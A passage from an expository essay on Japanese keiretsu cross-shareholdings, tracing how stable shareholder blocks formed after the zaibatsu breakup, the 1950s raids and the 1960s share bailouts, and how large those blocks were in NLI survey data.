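# Japanese keiretsu cross-shareholdings and the insulation of managers from outside shareholders

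## Background: keiretsu, main banks and stable shareholders

A keiretsu is a group of legally separate Japanese companies tied by shareholdings, trade, loans and personnel. Such groups were central to the Japanese economy from the 1950s to the early 2000s. Many of their members were listed on a stock exchange, and at the core companies of the largest groups each shareholder's stake was usually small. The managers of these core companies had little to fear from a buyer who wanted control or a majority of shareholders who wanted a different board, even though no dominant owner stood in the way of either. Morck and Nakamura (2005) claim in *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean*, a history of Japanese corporate ownership, that shareholders put less pressure on these managers than on those of even the most widely held company.

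In a cross-shareholding, two or more companies own shares in one another, either directly or in a circle. Suppose twenty companies each own 1.5 percent of another company. Together they own 30 percent of it, though its shareholder list shows no large owner. If they always vote with the current managers, an outside shareholder has to overcome that 30 percent in every contested vote. An outside shareholder is one with no business tie to the company and no understanding that it will support the managers. Insulation is the degree to which outside shareholders cannot remove managers or change their decisions, either by buying control or by voting.

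The system existed in its full form from the 1960s to the early 1990s. Much of it has since disappeared. Foreign investors now hold 34.7 percent of listed shares, the highest level on record in the ownership survey by JPX, the operator of the Tokyo exchange.

### Horizontal and vertical groups

A horizontal keiretsu spans many industries around a bank and has no parent company. Mitsubishi is the usual example. *Whither the Keiretsu, Japan's Business Networks?* (Lincoln and Shimotani, 2009) describes a leadership of three: the bank, the trading company and a large manufacturer, which at Mitsubishi is Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The older groups tried to include one large company from each major industry, so members seldom competed with each other. Members still traded fairly little within the group, although guests at Mitsubishi gatherings drank Kirin beer and guests at Sumitomo gatherings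 drank Asahi. The practice of including one company per industry may also explain why some companies were left out. Honda had extensive financial ties to Mitsubishi's bank but was not in the group's inner circle, and Morck and Nakamura suspect this was because the group already had a carmaker, Mitsubishi Motors.

The six large horizontal groups were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo, Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo. Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo grew out of zaibatsu, the family-owned combines that the American occupation broke up after the war. Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo formed later around large banks, though Fuyo also absorbed what remained of the Yasuda combine.

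A vertical keiretsu consists of a manufacturer and its suppliers or distributors, and the manufacturer holds larger stakes in them than they hold in it. According to Morck and Nakamura, Toyota owned between 15 and 30 percent of each of its main parts makers, and holdings by other companies in the group brought the group's total above half.

The two forms of keiretsu differed in whether a company's president had anyone above him. The president of a Toyota supplier could ignore outside investors, but he could hardly ignore Toyota. The president of a core Mitsubishi company had nobody above him, because the family holding company no longer existed and each of the other presidents in the group controlled only a small fraction of his company's shares.

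The groups had no clear boundaries. Toyota headed its own vertical group and also attended the meetings of Mitsui's presidents as an observer, while Hitachi had a seat in three horizontal groups at once. Any directory of members needs a cutoff for shareholdings or bank debt, and Lincoln and Shimotani accept that the cutoff is arbitrary. Estimates of the groups' weight therefore vary. Lincoln and Shimotani cite one author who credits the big six with 16 percent of total sales, and another who credits them with a quarter of national output and three quarters of the value of shares on the Tokyo exchange. Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer, the most forceful critics of the directories, conclude that the keiretsu are a fable. Van Uytsel (2025), in *Common Ownership*, sides with the majority of scholars, who think that the groups existed, as do Morck and Nakamura. The dispute over membership has limited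 importance for control, because a manager is safe if enough of his company's shares are in friendly hands, whatever group a directory assigns the holders to.

### The main bank and the presidents' club

A company's main bank was usually its largest lender and held some of its shares. *The Strategic Logic of Japanese Keiretsu, Main Banks and Cross-Shareholdings, Revisited* (Schaede 2006) describes how main banks supported their clients. The main bank knew the company's operations better than other lenders or investors did. It lent even to companies already deep in debt, and other banks then felt able to lend too because they relied on it to monitor the company. If the company got into serious trouble, the main bank led the rescue, arranging a workout outside the courts so that the company avoided bankruptcy. Toyota had no bank debt but still regarded Mitsui Bank as its main bank.

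The bank was therefore a shareholder with a lender's interests. The law capped its stake in another company at 10 percent from 1953 and at 5 percent from 1987, so its shareholding often mattered less to it than its loans. Schaede observes that banks cared more about steady sales, which paid the interest, than about profits. The bank was unlikely to help outside investors against a complacent management, at least until its loans were at risk.

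The presidents of a horizontal group's core companies met regularly as a presidents' club, typically monthly and with the group's bank as host. Vertical groups had no equivalent. Their manufacturers ran supplier associations, but these were loose and admitted firms from outside the group. Participants described the clubs as social gatherings, or at most as a place to talk about the general economy. This is hard to confirm or refute because the discussions were secret, although the members' names were public. Whatever they discussed, each president controlled votes in the others' companies and relied on their votes in his own. Morck and Nakamura point out that the members of Mitsubishi's club, acting together, could vote a controlling block in each company.

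### Reciprocal and one-way holdings

A stable shareholder is one that a company expects to keep its shares and to support the managers in office. A stable shareholding need not be reciprocal, though people often use the term as a synonym for cross-shareholding, in which two companies, such as a bank and a shipbuilder, own shares in each other. Companies usually owned no shares in the life insurers that held theirs, and often could not, because most of Japan's large life insurers were mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders and have no shares to buy. Banks and customers also held shares in companies that held none of theirs. Van Uytsel cites Schaede's warning, based on a study by the Nihon Life Institute, that a substantial part of all stable shareholding ran in one direction only. Current Japanese rules use a broader term, strategic shareholding, which covers any shares that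 a company holds for the sake of a business relationship and not as a pure investment, whether or not the holding is reciprocal.

This confusion affects the published figures. Van Uytsel himself puts cross-shareholding at above 60 percent of the market until 1995, but he counts everything that financial institutions, including insurers, and business corporations owned. His figure is closer to an upper limit on friendly holdings than to a measure of reciprocal ones. Schaede puts the combined stake of a group's companies in their fellow members at 20 to 30 percent, whereas Morck and Nakamura say that stable investors held a majority. If both are right, stable investors without reciprocal stakes must have held much of the difference.

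Reciprocal and one-way holders also had different reasons to be loyal. When two companies held each other's shares, each could respond to a hostile vote or a sale by doing the same. A one-way holder gave its support in return for business. Banks wanted to keep lending to the company, insurers wanted to sell policies to its employees, and suppliers wanted orders. That support presumably lasted about as long as the business did. Cross-held shares were also difficult to sell quietly. Each group company had a regular securities firm, which usually kept the certificates of the group's cross-holdings in its vault. According to Morck and Nakamura, a company could not sell without notifying that firm, which then told the company whose shares were for sale.

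### How shareholders discipline managers

Outside shareholders can put pressure on managers in three ways: by the purchase of control, by the vote and by selling.

When managers run a company badly, its shares trade below what they would be worth under better management. A buyer can then acquire a majority, replace the board and keep the gain. A takeover attempted against the board's wishes is called hostile. Some raiders want only greenmail, a payment above the market price for giving up their stake. Morck and Nakamura note that in the United States and Britain, the mere possibility of a bid seems to influence managers far more than the number of actual bids would suggest.

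Voting requires no change of ownership. Shareholders elect directors and can file proposals or put up rival candidates. A large institution may get much of what it wants just by telling managers how it intends to vote.

Dissatisfied shareholders can also sell. If enough of them do, the share price falls. The company then has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, managers who own shares lose money, and the company becomes cheaper for a bidder to buy.

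The most direct effect of a friendly block of shares is to make control harder to buy. If stable shareholders own more than half the shares and refuse to sell, a raider cannot buy a majority. A smaller block still helps, because the raider has to find a majority among fewer shares. Morck and Nakamura cite American evidence that blocks of as little as 5 percent held by management's allies can deflect a raid, since they give insiders a head start in accumulating stock. The usual American device is the white squire, a friendly company that buys a block of shares to keep it from a raider, without taking control. In a keiretsu, many companies filled this role together, each holding a small stake.

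The block also makes it harder for outsiders to win a shareholder vote, provided its members attend or give the managers their proxies. An outsider's proposal then needs nearly all the other votes to pass, and if the block is large enough, it fails even with all of them.

Cross-shareholding blocks cannot prevent outside shareholders from selling, and the share price falls as it would at any other company. But the fall affects managers less when no bidder can take advantage of it. Cross-shareholding was not the managers' only protection, because companies that relied on bank loans also had little need to please buyers of new shares. Schaede's figures show that large Japanese companies' debt was almost six times their equity in the mid-1970s. She also finds that they turned to bonds and new shares from the mid-1980s, so the protection from bank finance was already weakening while the blocks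 were still in place.

### The career-employee board

The directors of a typical large company in the 1980s were men who had joined it from university and risen through the ranks for about thirty years before reaching the board. The president had risen the same way and usually chose his successor from among his colleagues. Outside directors were rare. They often came from a bank or from the civil service, whose senior officials retired into industries their ministries had regulated, a practice called amakudari ("descent from heaven"). Such a board was the top layer of the staff, and most of its members owed their seats to the president they were supposed to supervise.

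These directors had good reasons to value independence from shareholders. Under lifetime employment, a large company's wage bill was nearly fixed, and many companies also carried heavy debts. Schaede concludes that survival was the companies' biggest concern and that any sale with even a thin positive margin was worth having. A shareholder who wanted higher dividends, fewer product lines or a sale of the company was asking the directors to risk the jobs of people they had worked with throughout their careers.

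Managers also had a personal interest in preventing takeovers. Morck and Nakamura list expensive housing, golf club membership, a car with a driver and access to special restaurants among the benefits of top managers in many Japanese companies. These benefits were not part of an executive's stated income and usually ended as soon as he left his post. An executive who lost his post in a takeover would therefore usually lose them too, while the shareholders would collect the premium.

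Morck and Nakamura regard the protection of managers as the main purpose of the keiretsu. They reject the explanation that managers blocked bids to save short-sighted shareholders from selling too cheaply, because tests have repeatedly failed to find such short-sightedness. Gilson and Roe (1993), in *Understanding the Japanese Keiretsu*, argued that bank shareholdings and cross-ownership also made production more efficient, so corporate governance alone cannot explain them. On that view, Toyota's stake in a parts maker supports their working relationship and, as a side effect, protects the parts maker from raiders. Researchers can study insulation without settling this disagreement about motive, because shares keep out a bidder equally well whether a company bought them to secure its supplies or to protect another company's managers.

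### What one should observe if insulation was real

Cross-shareholdings could insulate managers from outside shareholders only if a block of shareholders was large enough to decide votes and its members stayed loyal. Ownership data can help show how large the block was, formal models whether its members benefited from staying loyal, and historical documents why they bought the shares. The block should also have had observable effects.

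If cross-shareholdings insulated managers, hostile bids should have failed even when the bidder was already the largest shareholder. The histories of actual bids are a much better test of this than a shortage of bids, because raiders avoid well-run companies and expensive ones as well as hopeless targets.

Shareholder meetings should have been close to unanimous, even at companies whose results would have led shareholders elsewhere to revolt. Schaede describes the annual meetings of the period as lasting about twenty minutes, with passive shareholders accepting whatever the managers proposed. Friendly votes are only one possible cause of such quiet meetings. Most companies also held their meetings on the same day at the same hour, and sōkaiya, shareholders with gangster connections whom companies paid to protect the management, guarded the doors. Meeting records are therefore most informative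 when someone objected and the friendly shareholders had to respond.

If cross-shareholdings completely insulated managers from outside shareholders, a company whose share price had halved would have been no more likely to dismiss its president than one whose price had doubled. Statistics on executive dismissals can test this. But a bank could also force a president out, and a company in enough trouble for its bank to intervene has usually already lost its shareholders money. A link between shareholders' losses and dismissals would therefore show that someone was disciplining managers, but it could have been the bank rather than the shareholders.

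## How the blocks were built: the historical record

Individuals owned 69.1 percent of Japanese shares in 1949 and 23.9 percent in 1986, according to figures from the economist Masahiko Aoki cited in Kobayashi's *The Interaction Between Japanese Corporate Governance and Relational Contract Practice* (2005). Over the same years, financial institutions' holdings rose from 9.9 to 41.7 percent and business corporations' holdings rose from 5.6 to 24.5 percent. Managers may have arranged this shift to protect themselves from outside shareholders, or it may have happened for other reasons and protected them anyway.

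### The breakup of the zaibatsu

Before the war each large zaibatsu was a pyramid in which a family owned a holding company, the holding company controlled a first tier of companies, and those companies controlled others. In 1945 the Mitsui family still owned 63.6 percent of its holding company, which owned 53.9 percent of the shares in its ten first-tier companies. By then ownership gave the family little power, because the military government had taken over setting dividends and appointing managers.

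The Americans who occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952 blamed the zaibatsu for stifling competition and contributing to Japan's military aggression. On their orders, the Japanese government set up a Holding Company Liquidation Commission, which chose ten combines and 83 holding companies for dissolution. The families had to exchange their shares for ten-year government bonds that they could not sell, and inflation soon made the bonds almost worthless. The commission then disposed of shares with a face value of about 7.6 billion yen. Employees bought about 23 percent of them, and other buyers took the rest through auctions, underwriters and trust accounts. Morck and Nakamura estimate that the shares that passed from the families to the public represented more than 40 percent of all corporate assets in Japan. The number of shareholders in Japan rose from 1.7 million at the end of the war to 4.2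 million five years later. In 1949 and 1950, individuals held about 70 percent of the shares of a typical corporation.

The occupation authorities also purged the senior executives of zaibatsu companies. Their successors, who had no friendly block of shareholders behind them, formed presidents' clubs. The presidents of the former Mitsubishi companies began meeting for lunch on Fridays in June 1946, immediately after the Mitsubishi family council formally ended. Sumitomo's club followed in 1949 and Mitsui's around 1950. Lincoln and Shimotani describe the early clubs as a way for the new executives to share information and support one another. The Mitsubishi club began six years before the raid that supposedly gave its members the idea of cross-shareholding, so they cannot have founded it in response to the raid, although they did use it to organise their defence.

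Many of the new shareholders sold quickly. Employees typically cashed in their shares when the stock exchange reopened in May 1949, and the war had left most other potential investors too poor to hold risky assets for long. The Tokyo price index fell from 176.88 in September 1949 to 85.25 the following July.

The commission's handling of cross-held shares made the fall in share prices worse at the former zaibatsu companies. Suppose companies A and B each have physical assets worth 100 million yen and each own a million shares in the other. Each has two million shares outstanding at a price of 100 yen, so each company's stake in the other is worth 100 million yen and its total assets are 200 million. The commission takes both stakes, sells them to the public and keeps the money. Each company still has two million shares outstanding but only its physical assets to back them, so the price falls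 to 50 yen. By 1951 the shares of fifteen Mitsubishi companies were selling at 45 percent of the companies' book equity, and those of eight Sumitomo companies at 31 percent. These conditions favored raiders because control was cheap and most of the shares belonged to people who wanted cash.

### Limits on who could own shares

At first, Japanese law prevented companies from buying one another's shares. The Anti-Monopoly Law of 1947 banned holding companies, meaning companies with a quarter or more of their assets in the shares of others. It also barred manufacturers from owning shares in other companies and limited a financial institution to 5 percent of any one company's shares. An amendment in 1949 let manufacturers own shares again, and another in 1953 raised the limit for banks to 10 percent.

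Morck and Nakamura attribute the frequent amendments to corporate lobbying. The lobbying alone does not show why companies wanted the shares, since the freedom manufacturers gained in 1949 also let them take stakes in suppliers and so build vertical groups. The limits also constrained the banks less than they appear to, because the banks often voted additional shares through insurance and trust companies they controlled.

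The limits on banks applied to each holder separately, so twenty friendly institutions could each own 3 percent of a company. A president who wanted friendly shareholders to hold a majority had to assemble it from many small stakes. The individual stakes were therefore small partly because of American antitrust policy.

Article 210 of the Commercial Code prohibited a simpler defence against takeovers, which was for a company to buy its own shares. Directors of many companies feared takeovers in these years, and their companies began buying their own shares illegally and in secret. This is fairly strong evidence that the directors wanted to prevent takeovers, because such purchases win a company no customers or loans, although they may also have wanted to support the share price.

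### The raids on Yowa and Shirokiya

Yowa Properties (also spelled Youwa) had managed land and buildings for the Mitsubishi group. Kyujiro Fujinami, a former security guard at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, had become a well-known corporate raider. By 1952 he had bought 250,000 of Yowa's 720,000 shares, or 35 percent, and he demanded seats on the board.

The Mitsubishi Bank and the other companies in the presidents' club agreed to buy him out at 1,600 yen a share, when the market price was 240. His stake cost them 400 million yen, more than twice Yowa's entire market value of 173 million. Yowa could not buy him out itself because it was banned from buying its own shares. The Mitsubishi companies each took a small block of the stake to avoid breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law.

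Some of the money may have gone to protect the land as well as the managers. The occupation authorities had split Mitsubishi's property business into three in 1950. According to *Split into three by the dissolution of the zaibatsu*, an online company history, the raid threatened to transfer all the former Mitsubishi land and buildings to other owners and was the immediate trigger for the 1953 merger, in which Mitsubishi Estate absorbed Yowa. If the land was worth far more than Yowa's share price implied, 1,600 yen was less extravagant than it looks.

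Morck and Nakamura treat the raid as a turning point. They write that it "is thought to have" given top executives the idea of cross-shareholding among the former Mitsubishi companies, which would spare them from paying greenmail again, but they quote no president who said so. They do document the purchase, which shows that the presidents would act together and spend heavily to keep a stranger off the board of a Mitsubishi company.

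Hideki Yokoi's raid on Shirokiya, a Tokyo department store, went further. Yokoi had become rich by dealing with the occupation headquarters and, allegedly, on the black market. In 1953 he bought more than 40 percent of Shirokiya's shares, organised a shareholders' meeting and won control of the board. Shirokiya sued him, and four days later he lost control. He then had to ask Keita Goto, head of the Tokyu group, to mediate, and the store's main property later became part of a Tokyu department store. Yokoi afterwards claimed to have sacrificed himself for Shirokiya, which he thought would otherwise have become a third-rate store or an office building.

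The vote presumably alarmed presidents of other companies, because Yokoi had won a board with well under half the shares. He soon lost it, but he went on raiding other companies for two decades. Raiders also bid for Taisho Marine and Mitsui Real Estate, both former zaibatsu companies. Managers in the early 1950s had good reason to worry, and the companies of the three old zaibatsu built up their cross-holdings over the rest of the decade.

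### The second wave and the fear of foreign buyers

In the 1960s the Fuji, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi banks arranged for their clients, most of which lacked a common zaibatsu past, to buy shares in one another. This created the Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo groups. Morck and Nakamura say the banks "apparently" wanted to shield their clients' managers from hostile takeovers. The motive is uncertain because a bank also stood to gain from tying its borrowers more closely to itself.

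This second wave is usually explained by a fear of foreign takeovers. Japan joined the OECD in 1964 and began to lift its controls on foreign capital. According to Masuo (増尾) in *日本の株式所有の歴史的構造（４）*, a history of Japanese share ownership, companies felt in danger of takeover by foreign capital and worked to place their shares with stable shareholders, a practice known as antei kabunushi kōsaku (roughly, "stable shareholder operations"). Japanese officials and business leaders gave the same explanation.

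Weinstein (1996), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Keiretsu*, shows that much of the surge in cross-shareholding came between 1965 and 1971. He therefore doubts the popular account that traces it to a 1971 takeover law and a 1972 bid by the American company Bendix for part of a small firm called Jidosha Kiki. In his 1972 sample of presidents' club companies, the large commercial banks reached their 10 percent limit in only three of 124 opportunities, contrary to the same account's claim that group companies raised their stakes to the legal limit.

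He has broader objections too. Corporations, including financial ones, already owned 55 percent of all shares in 1966, and he asks why managers should have felt vulnerable at that level but safe once the figure reached 66 percent. Foreign ownership rose by only 0.9 percentage points over the period, while Japanese corporations bought an extra 11 percent of the market. Japanese companies also did not look like obvious takeover targets. From 1965 to 1975 the return on Tokyo shares exceeded the return on the American S&P index by about 100 percentage points, so their managers had hardly neglected shareholders.

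These objections are weaker than the ones about dates. The 55 percent is an average, and Weinstein acknowledges that a company well below it could still have been exposed. Foreign purchases are a poor measure of fear, because managers were reacting to what foreigners might do once the controls were gone. A successful defence would also have kept purchases low. The high returns after 1965 are consistent with shares having been undervalued that year. Weinstein concedes that the fear is hard to test because what people feared never happened.

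### How the state supplied the shares

Weinstein's own explanation begins with the crash of 1963, when the average share price on the main section of the Tokyo exchange fell by 27 percent between April and December. Early in 1964 the government and the banks set up the Japan Joint Securities Corporation to buy shares that seemed underpriced. Private banks and cheap loans from the Bank of Japan paid for the purchases. In its first year the corporation bought 1.6 billion shares, about 2 percent of all listed shares, for 190 billion yen.

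This did not stop the slump. In 1965 two securities firms, Yamaichi and Oi, failed after borrowing heavily against shares to buy more. The authorities then created a second body, the Japan Securities Holding Association, which by July had bought another 230 billion yen of shares from investment trusts and securities firms. Together the two bodies bought 5.2 percent of the shares on the Tokyo exchange.

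Prices recovered, and the two bodies had to sell the shares they had bought. The government said it wanted to place them with stable holders. Over the next five years corporations bought 90 percent of one body's shares and 75 percent of the other's. The Bank of Japan also helped banks buy shares. Between 1964 and 1970 the value of new shares bought by banks rose by about as much as the central bank's lending to them. In effect, the state had moved shares from failing investment trusts to companies that would keep them, partly with subsidised credit.

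Weinstein believes that these resales explain much of the faster growth in corporate shareholding in the late 1960s. They probably do not explain all of it, because three quarters to nine tenths of 5.2 percent is between four and five percent of the market, less than half of the 11 percent that corporations added. They also do not explain why companies were willing to hold the shares. According to Masuo, the released shares ended up with stable holders partly because managers feared foreign buyers. The two explanations fit together, since the bailout made many shares available and managers cared a great deal about who bought them.

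Companies could also add friendly shareholders through private placements, in which they issued new shares to buyers of their choice. Mark Mason, a historian of Japan's capital controls whom Weinstein discusses, argued that a 1966 change to the Commercial Code made placements easier. Two thirds of the existing shareholders had to vote against a placement to block it. Managers who could count on a little over a third of the votes could therefore place shares with more friends, and each placement would make the next one harder to block.

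Weinstein replies that private placements were too small to matter much. Even on generous assumptions, they could account for no more than 5 to 10 percent of the increase in corporate shareholding in the first two years of the 1970s, and for less over the whole period. In 1972, a record year for new shares, 498 listed companies issued stock, but only 43 issues were private placements. Existing shareholders also had some legal protection, since directors who sold shares to friends below their true value breached their duty of loyalty. The securities industry restricted the practice in 1973.

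### Taxes, insurance and the demand for loyal shareholders

Weinstein also argues that ordinary tax and financial policy had encouraged stable shareholding all along. Households could deduct life insurance premiums from their taxable income, and they had few other tax-free ways to save. In 1961, when 83 percent of taxpayers earned less than 500,000 yen, a taxpayer who put 60,000 yen into an insurance company's pension plan could deduct half of it. From 1962, company pension plans received tax advantages only if an insurer or a trust bank managed the money. Household savings therefore flowed to a few institutions that could buy large amounts of shares.

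Regulation then discouraged those institutions from competing on price. An agency exempt from the Anti-Monopoly Law set uniform rates for car, fire and accident insurance. An insurer that could not offer a corporate client a lower premium could instead offer to buy and hold the client's shares. A survey published in 1993 by the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan fits this account. It found that companies in Mitsui's presidents' club bought, on average, 88 percent of their property and casualty insurance from the group's own insurer, Mitsui Marine and Fire, which held shares in most of those companies.

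Weinstein presents this as an alternative to the view that Japanese business culture or the fear of foreigners produced the blocks. The explanation still depends on managers wanting protection, however. Price regulation explains why insurers competed by offering loyalty, but holding a client's shares could win business only if the client's managers valued a shareholder that would not sell.

His argument about vertical groups is less about control and more about tax. Companies with capital under 100 million yen paid 28 percent tax on their first 8 million yen of earnings, while most large companies paid 37.5 percent. Manufacturers therefore had a good reason to keep their suppliers as separate small companies, even without any threat of a hostile takeover.

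### Stakes acquired for other reasons

Franks, Mayer and Miyajima (2014), in *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*, describe a less deliberate process. They count as insiders all shareholders who get something from a company beyond the return on its shares, such as a bank that lends to it. By that definition, insiders held 21.9 percent of shares in the early 1950s and 56.3 percent in 1974. Franks and colleagues conclude that these arrangements "were not carefully crafted". Banks and other companies took stakes in firms in financial trouble in the 1950s, acquired shares from failed investment trusts in the 1960s and bought new shares at a discount in the 1970s.

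Blocks could form only if other shareholders gave up their shares, and individuals did so even though the occupation had given them much stronger legal rights than they had before the war. In the early twentieth century, the law protected small investors poorly, but many still bought shares. Franks and colleagues think they did so because they trusted the businessmen and families behind the companies. In 1907, 34 of the 50 companies in their sample had a well-connected businessman on the board who also sat on many others, and these companies had more shareholders. The zaibatsu families later played a similar role. After the occupation removed the families, small investors had to rely on the securities houses, whose abuses in the 1950s and early 1960s drove them away.

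This explains why the shares were for sale better than it explains who bought them. Banks may well have acquired their first stakes by accident, through a rescue or a bailout, but they could have sold them once the company or the market recovered, and mostly they did not. The claim about discounts in the 1970s also conflicts with Weinstein, who finds that after 1972 companies placed new shares privately at well above par value. His measure cannot show whether the shares were discounted, because par was usually far below the market price, and a buyer could pay much more than par and still pay less than the market price.

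Trade is another possible motive. Kobayashi argues that Japanese companies relied on long relationships because they found detailed contracts expensive to write, and that their ownership structure helped them signal a good reputation. He calls his evidence "indirect and suggestive". Some links through trade or rescue are easy to document. Toyota rescued the minicar maker Daihatsu in 1967 and brought it into its group. Other affiliates began as parts of the parent company. Toyota separated its parts maker, Nippondenso, and its sales company in the late 1940s under pressure from its banks. The rescue and the separations can both be explained without a takeover threat.

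The economist Yishay Yafeh argues that companies rearranged their ownership because they were performing badly. Morck and Nakamura reply that this is consistent with their own view, since poor results attract hostile bids. Weak share prices likewise gave managers a reason to find new buyers for their companies' shares, but also made those companies cheaper to take over. These motives are therefore hard to separate by looking at which companies built blocks. Separating them would require knowing whether badly performing companies that faced no takeover threat also built blocks.

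### Intent and effect

The case for a protective motive is strongest for the old zaibatsu groups in the early 1950s. Raids did occur, and the Mitsubishi presidents acted together and paid a price that is hard to explain by trade or rescue. The case is weaker for the bank-centred groups of the 1960s, because the bailout, cheap credit and insurers' search for clients would have moved many shares into corporate hands anyway. Kobayashi quotes the legal scholar Curtis Milhaupt, who wrote only that managers' fear of hostile bids "may have been an impetus" for cross-shareholding. The documents support about that much for the system as a whole, though a stronger conclusion is reasonable for Mitsubishi.

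Even proof that company presidents bought shares to keep raiders out would not show that the shares kept them out. The two raids that best explain why managers might have wanted blocks of cross-held shares don't test how well such blocks worked, because neither raider was defeated by an established one. Fujinami gave up his stake at Yowa because the Mitsubishi companies paid him almost seven times the market price, and Yokoi lost Shirokiya after a lawsuit.

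## How large the blocks were: ownership data and the dispute over them

Estimates of how much of the Japanese stock market was held by shareholders friendly to management around 1990 run from under 20 percent to over 70 percent. Many of them use the same data, the lists of large shareholders that the publisher Toyo Keizai compiled for each listed company. The lists give each holder's name and the size of its stake but not whether it was friendly, so researchers have to decide which holders to count. Most of the disagreement comes from that decision.

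### Stakes within the six groups

According to Schaede, a member of one of the six large horizontal groups owned, on average, 1 to 2 percent of each fellow member. She also reports that the members of a group together owned 25 percent of the group's stock in 1981 and 20 percent in 1999, averaged over the six groups, so the 1990 figure was probably a little over 20 percent. The three old zaibatsu groups always had higher figures than the three newer ones. By 1999 no group's members still owned as much as a third of one another's shares. These figures do not support Morck and Nakamura's statement that the core companies of a horizontal group collectively controlled a majority of each other's shares.

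The average stake and the average total are consistent only if many pairs of companies held no shares in each other. The groups had between 20 and 40 members. In a group of 30, stakes of 1 to 2 percent from each of the other 29 companies would add up to 29 to 58 percent, more than either of Schaede's totals. The 1 to 2 percent is therefore probably an average over only the stakes that existed, and fewer pairs of members were linked by shareholdings than diagrams of the groups suggest.

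### Reciprocal and stable holdings across the market

The most careful figures for the whole market come from *株式持ち合い状況調査 2003年度版* (2004), the last annual survey of cross-shareholding by the NLI Research Institute (ニッセイ基礎研究所), the research arm of the insurer Nippon Life. The institute identified which companies on Japan's stock exchanges (excluding JASDAQ, the market for smaller firms) owned shares in which others, and calculated two ratios for every year from 1987.

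The narrower ratio covers cross-held shares and counts both companies' stakes in full, however unequal they are. *The Relationship of Companies and Banks as Cross-Shareholdings Unwind* (Kuroki 2003), an English account of the previous year's survey, gives the example of Mizuho Financial Group and Nippon Steel, where one stake was 3.0 percent and the other 0.56 percent.

The wider ratio measures stable holdings, which consist of cross-held shares, all other shares that banks and insurers owned, shares in banks and insurers that business corporations owned, and stakes of 20 percent or more that a company held in an affiliate. In March 1991 cross-held shares made up 18.1 percent of the market's value and stable holdings 45.6 percent. By March 2004 these shares had fallen to 7.6 and 24.3 percent. The table splits the stable holdings by owner, as percentages of market value. Securities firms held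 the 0.1 percent missing from the table.

| Holder and type of stake | March 1991 | March 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks, reciprocal | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Business corporations, reciprocal | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Insurers, reciprocal | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Banks, one-way | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Insurers, one-way | 14.9 | 7.2 |
| Business corporations, other stable stakes | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| All stable holdings | 45.6 | 24.3 |

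In 1991 banks and insurers held 23.1 percent of the market through one-way stakes, meaning shares in companies that owned none of theirs. This was more than all reciprocal holdings combined, and insurers alone accounted for almost 15 percent of the market. The name "cross-shareholding" is therefore slightly misleading, since most of the block was not reciprocal.

The table also shows a change in the kind of protection. By 2004 only the other stable stakes of business corporations had grown, and these were mostly large stakes in affiliates. The presidents of such affiliates, like those of Toyota's suppliers, answered to a larger company.

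The stable ratio could be too high or too low. NLI counted every share that a bank or insurer owned as stable, without checking whether the owner would keep it or vote for the managers. But it left out smaller one-way stakes between business corporations, so a supplier's 1 percent stake in its customer did not count unless the customer also owned shares in the supplier. It also left out most shares held in the name of trust banks, because it could not separate the banks' own shares from those they held for clients.

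### Why the published totals differ so much

Totals above 60 percent, such as Van Uytsel's, count all shares owned by financial institutions and business corporations. Schaede gives the highest figure, 71 percent for corporations and large banks in 1987. For the same fiscal year, NLI puts stable holdings at 45.8 percent and reciprocal holdings at 18.5 percent. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things. The 71 percent figure shows how little individuals and foreigners owned, and the 18.5 percent figure shows how much companies owned in companies that also owned their shares. The 45.8 percent figure is the most relevant to insulation, because a one-way holder's vote protects a manager just as well as a reciprocal holder's, but not every company that owns shares will necessarily support management.

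On that measure, stable holders owned slightly less than half of Japanese shares by value. Morck and Nakamura's claim that stable investors held a majority must have been true of many companies, but it was not true of the market as a whole unless friendly investors also held many of the shares that NLI left out.

Disclosure rules also affect the totals, more than they would for most ownership statistics, because the blocks consisted of small stakes. In *株式持ち合い実態調査（98 年度）* (1999), NLI put cross-held shares at 16.02 percent of the market in March 1999, but its later series gives 13.3 percent for the same date. New rules had since freed companies from itemising any holding worth 1 percent or less of their own stated capital, and NLI recalculated the earlier years as if those rules had always applied. The recalculation also lowered the figure for March 1998 by about three percentage points. If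 the missing stakes were about as large in 1991, the real reciprocal total that year was nearer 21 percent than 18.

Inoue (井上), in *解消が加速する株式持合い*, explains that NLI also changed its own categories, counting non-life insurers as financial institutions for the first time in the survey for fiscal 1998. NLI had originally thought their holdings too small to matter. Figures with the same label are therefore not always comparable across editions.

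A third difficulty is that the ratios measure market value, whereas shareholders vote by the share. In the year to March 2000, the cross-holding ratio fell by 2.4 percentage points. NLI attributes only about a quarter of a point of this to reductions in the holdings, and almost two points to share prices, which rose faster at companies with few cross-holdings. The following year, reductions in the holdings took 1.3 points off the ratio, but it fell by only half a point because prices had moved the other way. Managers' protection therefore seems to have weakened more in the second year, even though the ratio fell more in the first.

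The latest figures using these definitions are for March 2004. NLI ended the survey in April 2005 because reciprocal stakes had become so small that it could no longer tell whether a company had sold a stake or no longer had to disclose it.

These percentages do not measure how many companies had friendly shareholders. Schaede reports that more than 17 percent of listed firms were "intertwined in mutual ownership" in the 1980s and early 1990s, but the NLI figure she is using is a share of market value. In March 1991, 95 percent of companies had at least one reciprocal shareholder, and 83 percent still did in March 2004. Kuroki found in 2003 that even among companies with no shareholder owning 20 percent or more, 93 percent had reciprocal holdings. Leaving aside financial institutions, almost all of these had several such relationships, and one had more than 60. He doubts that companies would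 have accumulated so many merely as investments, and concludes that they accepted the risk of owning shares in return for having their own shares held for the long term.

### What maps of the shareholding network measure

Physicists have also studied Japanese shareholdings as a complex network. In *Shareholding Networks in Japan*, Souma, Fujiwara and Aoyama mapped 2,303 listed companies and 53 unlisted financial institutions in March 2002, with a link from each shareholder to each company whose shares it owned. These 2,356 companies had 22,435 links, an average of between nine and ten each.

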